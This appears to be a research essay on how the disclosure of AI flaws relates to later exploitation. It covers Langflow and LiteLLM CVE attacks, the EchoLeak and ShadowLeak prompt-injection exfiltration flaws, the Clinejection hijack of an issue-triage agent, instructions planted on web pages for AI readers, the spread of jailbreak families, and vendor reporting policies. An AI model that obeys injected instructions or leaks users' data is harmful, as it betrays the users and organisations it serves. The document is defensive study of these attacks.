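VulnCheck again counts more. Garrity found 495 flaws whose first evidence of exploitation came in the first half of 2026, and 28 of them were in AI products. If Google's 1,500 flaws were spread evenly over eight months, about 1,100 appeared in that half-year, and 28 is 2.5% of that number. VulnCheck's ratio for all software was 1.4%. Attackers may therefore be unusually interested in AI software, but Google and VulnCheck each used their own definition of it. VulnCheck also runs decoys for some of these products, which makes it more likely to notice attacks on them.

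The number of AI flaws depends heavily on how they are defined. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counts 2,130 AI-related flaws in 2025, nearly four times as many as Google's figures allow for that year. Just over half of the AI flaws in Trend Micro's data are in graphics chips, similar hardware and the software that drives them.

The security company Expel gives an exploitation rate of 4.2% for more than 1,250 AI-related flaws, which would be about 50 flaws. But it accepts published demonstrations and forecasts of exploitation as evidence, so the rate isn't the share of flaws that were attacked. In its breakdown of ten products, nine have three flaws with "exploit evidence", the same number that Expel chose to describe for each, so these figures look more like a selection than a full count.

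### Langflow and LiteLLM

Langflow is a free program that lets people build AI agents by connecting blocks on a screen. On 17 March 2026 an advisory on GitHub described a flaw that let anyone run commands on a Langflow server without logging in. The security company Sysdig set up decoys within hours and recorded the first attack 20 hours after the advisory (*CVE-2026-33017*, 2026). Sysdig found no public exploit code on GitHub at the time. It concludes that attackers needed only the advisory, which named the faulty part of the program and explained how to abuse it.

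The attacks in the first 48 hours came from six internet addresses. Sysdig thinks one person was probably behind four of them, and the other two sent stolen data to the same server, so there may have been only two attackers. As in the OpenEMR case, the decoys went online after the announcement, so they couldn't have recorded any earlier attacks.

LiteLLM is a gateway that passes a company's requests to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, so it stores the access keys for those services. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, reports that someone tried to steal such keys 36 hours after a flaw in LiteLLM was disclosed. The 36 hours are counted from when the advisory entered GitHub's global database, which feeds automatic warnings to defenders. LiteLLM's developers had published the advisory on their own page four days earlier, where an attacker could have read it, so the delay counted from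 that date is just over five days. The attacker directly targeted the tables that hold the keys, but Clark saw no sign that anyone used a stolen key.

A second LiteLLM flaw took longer to be recorded as exploited. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* puts its disclosure in April 2026, and CIRCL (2026), Luxembourg's computer incident centre, records that CISA listed it as exploited on 8 June. Nobody has published details of the attacks. Attackers at first seemed to need a valid key to use the flaw, but researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai then showed that a flaw in another component let them do so without one. If the attackers used both flaws, the April disclosure alone may not have been enough for them.

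| Flaw | Made public | First evidence of attack | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | 17 March 2026 | 18 March | 20 hours |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42208 | 20 April (developers' page), 24 April (global database) | 26 April | 5 days, or 36 hours |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42271 | April 2026 | 8 June (CISA listing) | at most 68 days |

Attackers' interest in the second LiteLLM flaw lasted for months. Decoys run by the Shadowserver Foundation logged 167 connections aimed at it on 7 November, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026). The average for the previous 30 days was less than half the average for the previous 90, so interest was declining, though slowly.

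These cases became known because they were fast or because CISA singled them out, so they can't show the typical delay. *Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, 2026) gives a fuller list of attacked flaws in Langflow. Before 2026, there was evidence of attacks on only one Langflow flaw. By 11 August, VulnCheck had listed 11 more. CISA had listed six of the twelve, one of them five months after VulnCheck did.

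VulnCheck's dates can also be late. Reiter and colleagues describe an attacker who had used one of the flaws to take control of a decoy by 20 May. VulnCheck listed that flaw as exploited on 8 June, 19 days later.

Another attacker got into a decoy machine in April 2026 through a flaw that VulnCheck had listed as exploited a year earlier, and installed a program to mine cryptocurrency. In June the attacker used a newer Langflow flaw on the same machine, then moved on to other targets. New disclosures gave the attacker more options but were not needed for the first break-in.

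Attackers successfully exploited three flaws in VulnCheck's Langflow decoys, over 15,000 times in total. The number of real victims is unknown and may be small. VulnCheck's scans found only hundreds of Langflow servers that were still online and vulnerable, though owners may have patched others before the scans. More than 145,000 people have marked Langflow as a favourite on GitHub, and Sysdig infers from this that a large number of servers are exposed, but many people who like a program on GitHub never run it on a public server.

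### Prompt injections with a CVE, and one without

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's messages and files, send confidential data to an outsider. The recipient didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft gave the flaw a CVE number and a severity of 9.3 out of 10, and on 11 June Aim published it under the name EchoLeak. According to *EchoLeak* (2025), Microsoft said customers didn't need to do anything and that it had no evidence of attacks.

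We can learn little from EchoLeak about the effect of publication on attacks, because Microsoft had already fixed its service and the published method no longer worked on it. Any attack would have had to happen during the months when the flaw was secret, or target another company's assistant with a similar weakness.

It's also unclear whether a customer would have noticed an attack. In the demonstration, a Microsoft service sent the stolen data out on Copilot's behalf, so the victim's own computer didn't need to contact the attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same point about ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in a ChatGPT research tool that could read a user's Gmail. OpenAI's servers sent the request containing the stolen data, so it might not appear in the user's browser history or the employer's monitoring. OpenAI, like Microsoft,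 fixed the flaw before it became public, and there is no known campaign against real users. In both cases the best evidence of an attack would be in the service provider's records, which outsiders can't check.

A prompt injection flaw in Cline, a free AI tool for programmers, led to a real attack. In December 2025 Cline's maintainers gave an AI agent the job of sorting problem reports from the public. Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan, explains in *Clinejection* that this let anyone with a GitHub account take control of Cline's software release process. Khan told the maintainers privately on 1 January and, after more than five weeks without a fix, published the flaw on 9 February. They fixed it within half an hour.

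Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that someone used the flaw eight days after it was published to release an unauthorised version of Cline. For about eight hours, every programmer who updated Cline also received OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, records Cline's statement that it had found no sign of exposed user data and that OpenClaw wasn't malicious.

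*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an investigation of the incident, concludes that the attacker found Khan's test code in public and used it before Khan published the write-up. The unauthorised release came within eight days of the write-up, but it relied on a publishing key that was still valid on 17 February, so the attacker may have stolen the key while the flaw was open and waited to use it. In that case, the eight days don't measure how long it took to build an exploit. Khan's test code would still have helped the attacker, so this would be a case of accidental disclosure before the planned one.

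Attackers can try prompt injection without knowing of a flaw in a particular product, since the general method is well known. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for instructions that people had planted for AI systems to read. It then tested such instructions on models of different sizes, and they worked in 81 of 5,200 trials (1.6%). The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for closed models, whose weights can't be downloaded.

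A rate of 0.6% would still give 60 successes if AI systems read a page 10,000 times. The study also used archived copies of the pages from three, six and twelve months earlier to check how long the planted instructions had been there. These copies don't show how many AI systems read the instructions or whether anyone lost anything as a result. They also can't link the instructions to a particular disclosure, because the people who wrote them may never have read a security advisory.

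### How jailbreaks spread

Research on published jailbreaks has mostly tracked the prompts themselves. In *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen and colleagues collected prompts from public sites and sorted similar ones into groups they call communities. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) reports that they found 131 of these communities of prompts on platforms such as Reddit and Discord.

Some of these families lasted most of a year. One ran from 8 January to 11 October 2023 (276 days), and another from 10 February to 20 October (252 days). Two of the later major families appeared only on FlowGPT, a site for sharing prompts, after May 2023.

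A family's lifetime shows how long people kept sharing its prompts. They may have kept changing the wording because OpenAI had blocked earlier versions, so a nine-month lifetime doesn't mean that one prompt worked for nine months. The data also doesn't capture people who copied a prompt and used it privately, or who tried it once, got a refusal and gave up.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tried to approximate actual use more closely. It took old copies of JailbreakChat, a site where visitors voted on prompts, and estimated each prompt's votes on the days between copies. It then simulated users who choose prompts at random in proportion to their net votes, so a prompt with 300 net votes is chosen three times as often as one with 100. In a second version, users favour prompts that are gaining votes quickly, which helps to identify the day on which a prompt "goes viral". In the simulation, a few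 prompts grew to dominate and newer ones later displaced them.

This is a reasonable guess at how the popularity of prompts changes, but nobody observed the users. The results also measure each prompt's share of the day's jailbreaks, not how often it was used. If the total number of jailbreak attempts falls by 90%, a prompt's share can rise from 10% to 50% while its use falls by half. The study therefore can't show whether publishing a prompt increases misuse or only changes which prompt people choose.

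*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) examined more than two million conversations with AI models. It found that jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations and weren't becoming more complex over time. Users' messages stayed about as toxic as before, but the models' replies became less toxic in June 2023. Ignoring ties, a later reply picked at random would be less toxic than an earlier one about 61% of the time. This is an effect size of −0.217, where 0 means no difference and −1 means that every later reply is less toxic than every earlier one.

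The decline suggests that safeguards improved while jailbreaks were circulating publicly. But toxicity is a poor measure of the harm that worries governments, because a model can politely explain how to break into a computer. People planning a crime may also avoid services that let researchers study their conversations. The study also warns about the risks of academic disclosure, but it doesn't compare misuse before and after particular papers came out.

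### What AI companies agree to hear about

To measure the effect of a disclosure, researchers need to know when the flaw became public and how to recognise attacks that use it. For many AI flaws they know neither, partly because companies don't treat the flaws as something to report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. It found that 36% had no public way to report a flaw. Another 40% ran bug bounty programmes, which pay for reports, though ten of these were open only to invited researchers.

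Only 48 of the companies, or 18%, mentioned AI-specific problems. The developers of the models themselves did better than most: only 8% had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of companies that sell platforms for data science. Even where a policy mentions AI, it may exclude the flaws that are hardest to study:

| Type of problem | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
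| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts ("hallucination") | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small because most policies don't mention a given problem at all, but it is fairly clear that companies accept problems that resemble ordinary security flaws and often exclude problems with what a model says. Google says it excludes jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. That reasoning makes sense for a programme meant to protect Google's users, but it doesn't account for people whom a user might harm with the model's help.

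Other companies exclude reports because the problem has no measurable effect on security or doesn't occur reliably. If a model gives a forbidden answer in one attempt out of twenty, an engineer who repeats the test five times has a 77% chance of never seeing it. The company can then close the case even though the report may be accurate, whereas a report of ordinary software failing this unreliably might well be a mistake.

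Some companies accept reports of problems excluded from their bounty programmes through a separate channel, or consider unusual cases individually. But a researcher who reports a jailbreak as a security flaw and is rejected may have no case number, date for a fix or agreed publication date. If a jailbreak later appears on social media, it is hard to tell whether it is the same one or when the company first knew about it.

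Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 reported incidents involving 47 of the companies. Most of the incidents concerned harmful content, whereas companies and academic researchers focused on technical flaws. Public records of AI failures and company records of AI flaws therefore cover largely different problems, which makes it hard to trace whether a reported flaw later led to harm.

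### Legal risk and scattered reports

Researchers also have legal reasons to keep quiet. A "safe harbour" clause promises that a company won't take legal action against people who test its products in good faith and follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found such a clause in 67% of the policies that mention AI, but in only 18% of the others. In total, about 54 of the 264 companies, or one in five, offer one. A clause binds only the company that offers it, so someone who tests a jailbreak on five companies' models may still face legal action from four of them.

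The rules can be vague. Many policies tell researchers to obey "all applicable laws" without naming any. One forbids any action that could harm the company's language models, although a tester may not know what an attack will do until they try it. Researchers who have signed the confidentiality agreements described earlier face a further risk if they publish. These restrictions reduce what honest researchers can report about the models but don't stop criminals from testing them.

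Flaw reports that do get through end up in different places. For FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Four of them accept reports only about the company's own products. Reporters fill in between 7 and 53 pieces of information, depending on the system, and can stay anonymous in only three. Many researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Longpre and colleagues think this confusion is one reason people post so many jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly.

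Databases of AI incidents use different categories and often describe the same problem in different terms. Some accept flaws that haven't yet harmed anyone. Jailbreaks have no identifier as widely used as the CVE number is for software flaws, and AI companies don't publish logs of misuse that researchers could match to such an identifier.

### Three proposals for better records

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed "coordinated flaw disclosure" in 2024. It would extend the practice of reporting flaws privately and then publishing them to AI problems that aren't security flaws in the usual sense, such as bias. FLARE-AI uses a similarly broad definition, taken partly from their work, in which a flaw is anything that lets a system violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. A jailbreak therefore counts even if a company's bounty programme excludes it. Records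 of these flaws would show which promises about a model's behaviour had failed and when someone reported each failure.

In 2025 Longpre and others proposed a system for third-party flaw reporting, with standard reports, legal protection for outside researchers, and a way to send each report to every company affected by the flaw. Such reports could show when each company learned about a shared jailbreak and how long it took to respond. They could also give the first good estimate of how often jailbreaks are rediscovered. If 120 of 1,000 reports described a jailbreak that someone else had already reported independently, the rediscovery rate would be 12% for people who report jailbreaks, but still unknown for people who keep them secret.

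FLARE-AI (2026) turns these ideas into a reporting form with six required fields and up to 30 in all. Longpre and colleagues designed it with advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A researcher can fill it in once and send the report to several developers, coordination centres and databases, in a format that lets computers compare reports.

The details in a flaw report matter because one model may appear in many products. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the exact version of the model and how the person reporting a flaw accessed it, but most existing forms record only the model's name. If reports included the version, researchers could check whether a jailbreak still worked after an update, and whether a fix on the company's own website had reached other companies' products that use the same model.

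FLARE-AI accepts reports of incidents as well as flaws, so its records could contain both a jailbreak and a later attack that used it, but somebody would first have to recognise the connection and report it. Researchers can also download a finished report without sending it to anyone. In Longpre and colleagues' comparison of reporting systems, FLARE-AI isn't marked as offering public disclosure, although it can pass reports to databases that do. Even a complete public register would show only when a jailbreak became known, and AI companies would still hold the records of how many people used it afterwards.
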